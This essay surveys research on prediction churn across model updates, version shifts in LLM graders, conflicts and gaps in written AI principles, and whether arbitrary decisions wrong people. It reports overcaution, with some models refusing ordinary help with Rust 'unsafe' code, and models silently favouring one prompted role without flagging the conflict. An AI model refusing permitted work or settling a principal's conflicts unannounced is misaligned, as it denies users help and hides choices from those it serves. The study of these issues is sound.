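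Suppose an update reverses the decision on a loan application, and the lender tells the applicant that the new model is more accurate. That is true, but at 19% churn the new version is right in only 10 of every 19 disagreements, so its higher accuracy gives her little reason to accept the new decision over the old one. She may have a better reason if the update took account of something relevant about her, such as a debt she recently repaid.

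*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that accuracy alone doesn't reveal churn. If a developer reports churn and both versions' accuracies on the same yes-or-no cases, readers can calculate the negative flips from the equations above.

Counting flips directly is harder than counting churn because it requires knowing the right answers. A lender can compare two versions' decisions on this week's applications, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It's also impossible to count flips on requirements that nobody wrote down.

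### Whether the Rashomon set predicts churn

Before an update, the developer has only the current version, so they can't measure churn directly. Watson-Daniels and colleagues asked whether a later update will change decisions for the same people on whom equally good models already disagree. If so, a developer could estimate churn in advance by training a few alternative models.

They trained small neural networks on three datasets to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a credit customer will default, and whether a mortgage applicant will get a loan. To approximate the Rashomon set, they trained networks with different random seeds and recorded the people on whom those networks disagreed. To imitate a large update, they trained the old version on a random half of the records and the new version on all of them. For a small update, they trained the old version on 95% of the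 records.

| Dataset | Ambiguity | Churn, large update | Churn, small update | Changed cases flagged in advance, large update | Changed cases flagged in advance, small update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 58% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 47% | 85% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 68% | 78% |

The overlap is far greater than chance would produce. In the credit data, the networks disagreed about 5.3% of customers, and that group included 85% of the customers whose predictions changed after the small update. A random group of the same size would have included about 5% of them. But after the large update, more than half of the changed predictions were for customers on whom all the networks had agreed.

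The warning also covers many people whose predictions stay the same. The credit figures imply that predictions changed for a little under half of the flagged customers in the small update. A developer could reasonably use the flagged group to decide whose cases to review, but not to tell particular customers that the decisions about them are about to change.

Ambiguity is a less reliable guide to the total amount of churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that it tends to be slightly higher than churn. This was true for all the small updates, but churn from the large update was higher than ambiguity on two of the three datasets. They also tested networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. These networks had much higher ambiguity, 10% to 14%, and flagged 81% to 91% of the cases that changed in small updates but only 44% to 67% in large ones.

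A likely explanation is that changing the seed varies only the random part of training, while adding new records also changes the data the model learns from. The more new records there are, the less we can learn about their effects from the old Rashomon set. An earlier workshop abstract, *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn*, concluded that the two measures capture "distinct notions of arbitrariness". The later results fit that view, since the two groups of people overlap but are not the same.

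All the updates in the experiment added more records of the same kind. Lenders also update models when the economy changes, when they have new facts about applicants, or when they want to predict something else. A Rashomon set built beforehand contains no information about such changes. Other researchers try to predict which individual cases will flip. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) does this by training one extra model.

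### Graders that become harsher or more lenient

Language models now mark essays, compare answers and rate search results. When a newer model comes out, the people running these systems often switch to it but keep the same instructions and pass mark.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how this affects essay marks. The study was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve language models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model marked every essay three times on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000.

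| Update | Old version compared with human marks | New version compared with human marks | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 |

(The one-point mismatches come from rounding.) Two updates moved the marks closer to the human ones and three moved them further away. The two Sonnet updates moved the marks in opposite directions, so the effect of a provider's last update doesn't reliably predict the effect of its next one.

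Sunkavalli tested whether chance could explain the shifts. If the version made no difference, the gap between an essay's two marks would be equally likely to favour either version. Sunkavalli therefore reversed the signs of these gaps at random, many times over, to see how large a shift chance alone could produce across the five pairs. All five observed shifts were larger than 99% of the shifts produced this way.

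One hypothesis, "silent drift", predicted that an update would make a model harsher or more lenient without changing its agreement with human markers, so anyone monitoring agreement would miss the change. The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps between marks more than small ones. The data refuted the hypothesis. None of the five pairs met the test for unchanged agreement, and in four, agreement clearly rose or fell.

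The result depends on how one measures agreement. Weighted kappa falls when a marker is consistently too harsh, but correlation, another common measure, is unaffected by the overall level of the marks. The correlation with human marks was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6. A school that checked only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement while its students lost an average of 133 points. If it marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the students' writing would appear to have become much worse.

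Chance variation between runs can't explain average shifts of this size over nearly a thousand essays, each marked three times. But the models' weights may not be the only cause. All twelve models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, some under names that the provider can redirect to something else, so each comparison covers the weights and the surrounding software together. As a check, Sunkavalli had every model mark the same twelve essays at the beginning, middle and end of the study. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it started a second set, in English. The version comparisons use only the Portuguese essays.

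The wording of the instructions also matters. Rewording the marking guide left the models' ranking by harshness much the same in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English, so a shift measured with one set of instructions may not appear with another.

### Separating a new version from a noisy one

An average shift doesn't show whether individual essays or applicants change rank. If every mark falls by 133 points, a school that admits the top 30% will admit the same students as before. Comparing the admission lists from before and after the update shows which decisions changed, but the update may not have caused all of those changes, because a language model can produce a different list each time it runs.

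Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had language models score several hundred machine-learning research proposals and looked at which ones made the top 30%. They ran each version twice on the same proposals, then compared the turnover in the top 30% between two runs of one version with the turnover between the old and new versions. For three of the updates, they used models whose weights anyone can download, so nobody could alter the weights during the study.

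| Update | Turnover when the old version runs twice | Turnover when the new version runs twice | Extra turnover between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 24% | 29% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 24% | 11% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 38% | 3% | 14 points |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | not measured | 18% | 9 points |

The extra turnover is the total turnover minus the average of the same-version figures. For Qwen, total turnover is about 38%, and roughly two thirds of that would have happened without any update. The proportion is similar for the GPT models, but for Gemma, about two thirds of the turnover came from the new version.

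The extra turnover in the table comes from total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34% for the three downloadable pairs. It shouldn't be combined with the paper's headline figures for the same updates, 37%, 39% and 59%, because those come from single runs. The Mistral figures are particularly hard to interpret because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% depended mostly on the tie-breaking rule. Its turnover of 3% shows only that this rule was consistent.

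The three downloadable pairs changed in different ways. The newer Qwen was more lenient on strong and weak proposals alike, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The newer Gemma was much harsher on proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and more lenient on those they had rated highly. These changes largely cancelled out, so its average score shifted by only 0.11 standard deviations. The newer Mistral still wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave nearly every proposal the same score.

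Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions differed because one had more information about the topics. They gave both versions the same list of facts about each proposal, which barely changed the gap between them. Lists of irrelevant facts changed it at least as much, so the small change seems to come from adding text of any kind.

High turnover isn't necessarily bad, because turnover, like churn, includes both corrections and new mistakes. Gemma's update reordered the list more than Qwen's or Mistral's did, but probably improved it. Of the six downloadable models, the newer Gemma agreed best with human reviewers about which proposals were sound, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

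This design gives the best evidence that a change comes from the model itself, because the weights, instructions and settings were fixed. But the effect depends on how the model is used. Rewording the instructions restored part of the newer Mistral's range of scores, and the same model could easily tell good code from flawed code. The study doesn't show what in the newer models' training caused the changes, and the newer Gemma is also larger than the old one. For the GPT models, Zhang and Yang used dated versions, but OpenAI could still have changed the software around them.

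### Gains that hide losses

To test whether a new version is better, researchers often use McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of positive and negative flips. If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a large imbalance is unlikely. Cases on which the versions agree don't affect the result.

The result therefore depends on churn as well as on the gain in accuracy. If the model that improves from 90% to 91% is tested on 1,000 cases, 1% churn means 10 positive flips and no negative ones. Coin tosses would produce an imbalance that large only about once in 500 tries, so the test detects the gain. At 19% churn, there are 100 positive flips and 90 negative ones. Coin tosses would produce an imbalance that large about half the time, so the test does not detect the same gain.

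*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 such tests on language models that judge other models' answers. The tests compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases of a hosted model, MiniMax M2, on four datasets. After correction for the number of tests, only two differences were significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, and the next, with 4 billion. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% with the smaller model to 62% with the larger. None of the nine tests on MiniMax releases showed a significant difference.

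The non-significant results for the MiniMax updates mean that gains and losses were roughly balanced, but there could still have been many of both. For example, if an update produced 60 positive flips and 60 negative ones on the set of 419 tricky comparisons, the test would detect no difference in accuracy, although the two versions would disagree on 29% of the examples.

Yang and colleagues use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the difficulty of explaining a change in scores after someone replaces the judge. The new judge may be more capable, biased in a different way, or weaker on some kinds of question, or the software may read its answers differently. The latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places, so answer order may partly explain why two versions disagree about an example. The study's design can't separate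 these causes. The Qwen3 comparison is mostly about size, and the MiniMax releases may differ in many ways that the company hasn't described.

Counting the losses directly shows more clearly what an update changes. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, changed the model version, and compared the grades with human ones. They call a negative flip a "regression".

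With the simpler of the two sets of instructions, the rate was lowest, at 2.3%, for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and highest, at 28.0%, for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. These figures fit as percentages of all judgments, but they can't be percentages of the judgments that the old version got right, which is how the paper describes them. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points between the two GPT models, so at least 20% of all judgments must have been negative flips. GPT-4o Mini was right about 60% of the time at most, and 28% of those correct judgments would be only 17% of the total. If the rate is a percentage of all judgments, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right, rather than 28%.

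Even updates that raised accuracy made some correct judgments wrong. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced these negative flips in 6.7% of cases. Going back from 3.1 to 3 would produce them in 21.8%, so the update must have corrected that share of the judgments. The difference of 15 points matches the rise in accuracy. Total churn was higher than the sum of the two rates because, on a four-point scale, both versions can be wrong and still disagree.

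The size of the losses depended on the instructions. Under the second set, the model answered a series of questions about each passage before grading it. This lowered the rate of negative flips in the GPT update from 28.0% to 11.5%, but raised it from 4.8% to 11.5% in the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. Neither set is safer in general, and users of one learn very little from a rate measured with the other.

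Yu and colleagues tried to rule out run-to-run variation by running each Gemini Flash model three times. Overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, which they took as confirmation that the changes came from the models. This supports their findings about overall accuracy, but equally accurate runs can disagree about individual passages, so the check doesn't show how many of the negative flips would have appeared without an update. That uncertainty hardly matters for a negative flip rate of 28%, but it could matter a great deal for one of 2.3%. They did not check the GPT models this way, and they assumed that the downloadable models would give the same answers every time.

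They also asked another language model to compare the old and new versions' reasoning and explain each loss. With the simpler instructions, the most common diagnosis was that the new version had put too much weight on one detail of the passage. With the question-by-question instructions, 18% of the losses came from a final grade that contradicted the model's own reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of the nearly 12,000 diagnoses themselves, so these explanations are tentative.

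### When a different version answers

All these comparisons assume that the requested version produced the responses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, recorded which version of a hosted language model answered each request, and found that a version other than the one requested had handled 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the response naming the model. The substitutions affected 30% of the cases in one dataset and 68% in another. Without that field, anyone comparing the model's performance on the two datasets could have mistaken a difference between versions for a difference between the datasets.

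## What written principles leave open in language models

Developers of a language model can describe the behaviour they want in plain words, whereas a lender that wants more than accuracy from its classifier has to express each extra requirement as a number. OpenAI publishes a long document called the Model Spec for this purpose, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These documents rule out a lot of bad behaviour, but two models can follow the same document equally well and still treat the same user differently.

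### How principles enter training

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators may get little guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

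Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a language model for much of this work. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. A model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using one randomly drawn principle, and the original model revises the answer. Developers then train on the revisions. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and these choices replace those of human annotators. The method includes no explicit check that the principle applies to the case. If two principles conflict, the one used for a given comparison depends on the random draw.

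*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that the random seed also matters here, because it can change which answers a model gives during training and therefore which rewards it receives.

### Measuring alignment discretion

Alignment discretion is the judgment left to annotators and models where written principles conflict or give no guidance. Suppose a user feels tired and can't concentrate. "Be accurate", "refer people to experts" and "reduce anxiety" are all sensible principles. An annotator who cares most about accuracy may prefer an answer that lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, while one who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer advice to relax and get some sleep.

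To find where discretion comes in, Buyl and colleagues take each pair of answers and ask, for one principle at a time, which answer fits it better, allowing "neither" as a reply. There are three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

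Under consensus, the principles already determine the better answer, so an annotator who picks the other one is using discretion arbitrarily. The measure of arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which this happens, excluding pairs where the annotator has no preference.

Conflicts reveal an annotator's priorities. For two principles $c$ and $c'$, the "supremacy" of $c$ is the share of their conflicts in which the annotator sides with $c$. With 21 principles there are 210 such pairs, so the researchers summarise them by giving each principle a weight $w$, much as chess ratings summarise many games:

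$$\text{supremacy of } c \text{ over } c' \ \approx\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}$$

If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 cases and an annotator sides with "avoid harm" in 80 of them, the weights of the two principles should differ by about 1.4. To compare two annotators, the researchers rank the principles by weight for each and calculate the share of pairs that the annotators put in opposite order. This share, called the "discretion discrepancy", is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% on average for unrelated ones. It is a different measure from the discrepancy of a Rashomon set.

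Buyl and colleagues applied the measures to two public datasets of human choices about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They took their 21 principles from a project that gathered public input for a constitution. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one fitted each principle better. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The table gives results for some of the annotators.

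| Annotator | Arbitrary choices, HH | Arbitrary choices, PKU | Ranking differs from humans', HH | Ranking differs from humans', PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after feedback training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
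| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o looks almost free of arbitrariness because the test compares its choices with its own reading of the principles. The test also compares human annotators' choices with GPT-4o's reading, and the annotators may never have seen those principles, since neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it. A "consensus" can also rest on a single principle if the other twenty favor neither response. The 28.9% is therefore poor evidence that annotators choose at random.

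In the ranking of principles on HH, the human annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, but no principle took priority in every conflict. The reward model reproduced most of this ranking, while DeepSeek-V3's ranking was about as far from the annotators' as a random ranking would be. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model therefore changes which principles take priority, even if the list of principles stays the same.

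Feedback training did not bring Llama-3's ranking any closer to the human one, and Buyl and colleagues suggest that such training may not pass on human priorities. The result may be partly due to their test, because the model was trained to write answers but tested on choosing between answers that others had written. Even before the training, it chose against the consensus on HH more than half the time.

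Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but tends to create more conflict between principles, while narrowing them reduces conflict but leaves more cases uncovered.

### Different answers under one specification

Models built to follow the same specification should diverge where it leaves room for judgment. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by having language models write over 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered, including five from OpenAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value.

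The researchers sampled 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models differed sharply. Three models from different companies then graded each answer for compliance with the full Model Spec, and a majority vote decided whether it passed. On 17.9% of the requests, all five answers passed. These sets of answers are the language-model counterpart of a Rashomon set, with compliance in place of accuracy.

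All five answers failed on another 5.1% of the requests, compared with 1.1% of requests drawn at random from the whole collection. Some of these failures came from conflicting principles. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid enabling harm. For some requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model violates one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

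The three graders often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and chance-corrected agreement across all three was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the refusal because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the Model Spec allows users to have their own text transformed. If a developer used one of these two graders in training, the choice of grader would determine whether the refusal was rewarded or penalised.

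Graders can also follow a rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a passage of the Model Spec that says models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The graders failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR would prevent the harm.

Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a flaw in the document. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec shaped which model, and that models also differ in training and ability. Comparing models' answers also won't expose a contradiction that every model happens to resolve the same way.

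Xie and colleagues therefore searched the text itself for contradictions. The Model Spec ranks its sections by authority, which settles conflicts between rules at different levels but not between rules at the same level. The researchers split the document into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and used a language model to search for situations in which no answer could satisfy both of two rules. The model produced 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on some code and wants only the code back, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs.

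OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began discussing the five cases internally. Finding only five cases among 405 rules suggests that outright contradiction explains only a little of the divergence, although the search may have missed contradictions between rules in different groups. Much of the rest probably comes from trade-offs between principles and from words such as "objective", which reasonable readers apply differently.

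### How far more detail helps

Luxi He and colleagues turned 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution into rules and asked five models whether answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them. Better drafting can remove much of this disagreement.

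Some of this probably comes from how the researchers converted the principles. The originals were for choosing the better of two answers, while the new rules set absolute requirements that are hard to apply to, say, a recipe. The rewordings that worked best fit this explanation. One rule said an answer must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 across twelve ways of reading the rule, such as narrowly or broadly. Changing it to "must not promote or condone" cut the disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027. A recipe clearly complies with the new version, but that version is also weaker, since an answer may now say nothing about slavery. Most of the people who checked the change did not think it substantially altered the meaning.

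Berlin and Swanda (2026), two Cisco researchers, provide the best evidence that more detailed definitions reduce disagreement between models. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, they replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with much longer documents full of exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document runs to over 300 lines. Models then labelled real conversations using each version. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when using the paragraph, but in only 0.4 per 1,000 when using the long document.

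These rates describe ordinary traffic, in which harmful conversations are rare and most labels are easy. The sample contained a much larger share of suspicious conversations. In about 3,600 conversations, the three strongest models produced 191 disagreements, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda read some of these and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a real but different provision of the document. Role-play aimed at a real person was a frequent example. The document didn't settle how suspicious of the user to be. It set a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models applied those words differently too.

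A more detailed rule can therefore greatly reduce the number of disputed cases when the task is to give a yes-or-no label, though this is a much narrower task than writing a good answer. Agreement also doesn't prove that the rule is good, since a precise definition may classify some cases wrongly.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Businesses that build on a language model write their own instructions, called a prompt, and leave much out because they expect the model to fill the gaps sensibly. For example, a travel company may rely on the model's visa reminders without ever having thought to ask for them, and an update can then remove them.

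In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (trip advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked the answers against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was much higher for formatting requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather (22.9%).

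The researchers then ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Most requirements were met at least about as often as before. But performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompts left unstated, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A company that tests only what its prompt asks for would miss such changes.

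Stating every requirement can also make models worse at following them. As the number of requirements in the prompt rose, performance on them fell by as much as 19%, and smaller models had more trouble than larger ones. Models can probably handle more requirements now, because the best ones in Berlin and Swanda's 2026 study could apply definitions hundreds of lines long. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest in its family, still did much worse than the others.

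### Conflicts that models settle silently

A prompt can also ask for two things that conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeking and risk-averse, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models pointed out the conflict 72% of the time. When they were simply given a task, only 22% of their answers declared the conflict, while another 36% mentioned some tension and 42% gave no sign of it. The direct question may have prompted some of the 72%, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

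In 45% of the answers, the model followed one role and dropped the other. In 30% it offered a compromise, but about a third of the compromises leaned to one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. Among the compromises for this pair, 62% leaned towards the buyer.

The way the prompt combined the two roles also affected the answers. Describing both sets of traits without naming the roles made one-sided answers more common, while assigning the roles one after the other ("As A… As B…") led more models to answer separately for each. On average, about 28% of answers would have to change category to make the results of two such versions match, compared with 3% for ordinary paraphrases. A business that rewords its prompt in this way could therefore change how its assistant resolves a conflict without meaning to.

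Lee and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models and used another language model to classify the answers, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems. But the study identifies a problem that consistency checks would miss. An assistant that always favours buyers gives consistent answers, yet nobody has told the business or the seller that there was a choice to make.

### When different answers are harmless

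Many requests have several good answers, so some variation between models is not a fault. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the correct answers to a question from the ones a particular model can produce, and treats answers with the same meaning as one answer. Two models may therefore cover different parts of the correct set without either being wrong. Drafters may also have good reasons to leave a rule loose. He and colleagues note that broad standards can adapt to unforeseen cases, and Buyl and colleagues argue that every system of rules needs some discretion.

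This is a good defence of variety in wording, style and emphasis. A traveller who asks for a week in China has no complaint if one model suggests temples and another restaurants. The defence is much weaker when the difference affects what someone is granted, refused or told to do. The table applies this distinction to examples from Yang and colleagues' travel task and from Zhang and colleagues.

| Request | How answers can differ | What changes for the user |
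|---|---|---|
| A week's itinerary | different sights | nothing important |
| A trip abroad | with or without a visa reminder | may be turned away at the border |
| Code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of the language | some models help, others refuse | granted or refused |
| Instructions for a home-made gun for self-defence | all refuse, but only some suggest safer alternatives | told how to stay safe, or not |

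The Rust refusals are mistakes and can't be excused on the grounds that several answers were acceptable. The self-defence case is harder, because every answer complied with the Model Spec. The refusals were as safe as the helpful answers, but a frightened person would get useful help from one model and none from another.

Counts of disagreement often mix the two kinds of difference. Zhang and colleagues found over 70,000 requests on which most of the twelve models diverged substantially, but they scored answers by how strongly each favoured a value, so a change of emphasis can get the same score as a refusal. Comparing the wording would be no better, because "You can wait until Monday to see a doctor" and "You can't wait until Monday to see a doctor" are almost identical but give a patient opposite advice.

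## Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects

A lender using Rule A, which approves everyone with a steady job, turns down an applicant who has savings but no job. She learns that Rule B, which is equally accurate, would have approved her, and complains that the decision was arbitrary. Measures such as ambiguity count the people who could make this complaint, but they can't show whether the complaint is justified.

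Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary refusal by an employer or lender wrongs nobody, except in some special cases. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, think a lender owes a refused applicant a better answer than "our model is accurate".

### What "arbitrary" can mean

Arbitrary decisions may be unpredictable, and people find it hard to plan if lenders and employers keep changing what they look for. Creel and Hellman accept this but doubt that anyone has a general right to predictable decisions. They imagine an employer who advertises certain qualifications, interviews three candidates who have them, and realises during the interviews that the job needs something else. If she hires a different sort of person, she doesn't seem to have wronged the three, even though they relied on the advertisement.

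"Arbitrary" may also mean unconstrained by rules. An official who decides on a whim is arbitrary in this sense, but a classifier isn't, because it applies a fixed formula to every file. The description fits a language model better, since its answer about the same file can vary from run to run. Creel and Hellman would reply that a rule can include drawing at random. An applicant might also object that she can't understand the formula. They answer that explanations are valuable for other reasons, such as exposing discrimination or letting her correct a false record of bankruptcy, and that these reasons don't give her a right to a rule she can understand.

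The remaining meaning is "unreasonable", which depends on whose interests the reason has to serve. If the lender had a duty to act for the public or for the applicant, breaking that duty would be wrong because it neglected their interests, and calling the decision arbitrary would add nothing. The other possibility is that the reason has to serve the lender's own aims. Creel and Hellman think this is closest to what rejected applicants usually mean, which is that the lender turned them down for no reason or used a method that doesn't serve even the lender's own purposes.

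They add that a mistake about one person doesn't make a method arbitrary, because every method makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that another method would serve the lender better across all its cases. The test also depends on the evidence the lender had at the time, so a lender that adopts a well-tested model has acted sensibly even if the model later performs badly.

### The argument about single decisions

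With the meaning settled, the argument has four steps:

1. A lender decides arbitrarily if the evidence suggests that its method serves its own aims worse than another method it could use.
2. This arbitrariness wrongs the applicant only if the lender owes it to her to serve its own aims well.
3. The lender should take her interests into account, but it doesn't owe it to her to be good at making money.
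4. So the arbitrariness does not, in itself, wrong her.

Creel and Hellman support the third step by pointing out that the opposite claim would be odd, because the borrower would be telling the lender that it owes her a duty to act in its own interest.

Creel and Hellman allow several exceptions. An employer who promises to use certain criteria may wrong applicants by using others. People who relied on certain criteria may sometimes have a similar claim, for example if they earned a degree because a type of job required it, though Creel and Hellman are unsure how far this goes. Refusing someone because of her race wrongs her even if race predicts something the employer cares about. Courts owe defendants accuracy because so much is at stake. Creel and Hellman also object when many decision-makers exclude the same person.

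The second step is the most doubtful. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. This is bad for the team, but a runner who loses her place can also complain that the coach showed her a lack of respect by taking something important from her without a good reason. The chapter argues that decision-makers owe people some justification when the stakes are high, even if those people can try elsewhere. The coach owes the runner this justification because of what she loses, whether or not the coach has any duty to win races.

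Creel and Hellman consider a similar complaint about lotteries, that someone denied an important good should at least get a reason, even a selfish one. They reply that a lender may have a reason for holding a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest method. That is a good defence of lotteries, but the coach can't plausibly say that sneaker colour is a fair way to choose.

Their own view of widespread exclusion also gives a reason to doubt the second step. They hold that being shut out by many lenders is a harm large enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary method can't provide. If the harm needs a justification because of its size, then a single refusal that does enough harm should need one too. The argument is therefore convincing for small losses, such as missing one of many similar jobs, but less so for a decision that could change someone's life.

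### What a lender can tell the person it rejects

Black and colleagues start from the explanation a lender would naturally give a rejected applicant, that it used the most accurate model available and that model rejected her. This works only if there is a single most accurate model. If an equally accurate model would have approved her, accuracy is no reason to prefer the one that rejected her, and the lender needs a further reason for its choice.

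Creel and Hellman's preferred definition of arbitrariness doesn't address the choice between Rule A and Rule B. The two rules serve the lender equally well, so using either is non-arbitrary under that definition. Creel and Hellman say the same of equally good models in general, and add that the decision-maker has no self-interested reason to pick one over another. The lender can explain that it used Rule A because it had nothing better, but not why it chose Rule A over Rule B, even though that choice determined who got the loan. Creel and Hellman could reply that if using a bad method wrongs nobody, using one of two good methods can't either, but this reply relies on the disputed second step.

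However, the applicant's question may have no answer. The lender can afford only fifty loans, and its records give no reason to prefer applicants with only a job to those with only savings. If every rejected applicant were owed a reason why she in particular was rejected, a lender in this position could not give one.

It is more reasonable to demand that the lender have a defensible way of settling such ties, and Black and colleagues propose something close to this. They distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody thought about, from random ones, which someone deliberately left to chance, and they accept random choices where the lender can justify using chance. They want developers to write down what a model must achieve besides accuracy and how they will choose among the models that qualify.

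Their argument also needs some limit on which alternative models count. They suggest that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that reverses a given person's prediction. If the family of formulas is flexible enough, a developer can often construct one by changing the predictions for that person and one other, so that one change adds a mistake and the other removes one. But if every rejected applicant can point to such a model, its existence doesn't distinguish one applicant's case from another's.

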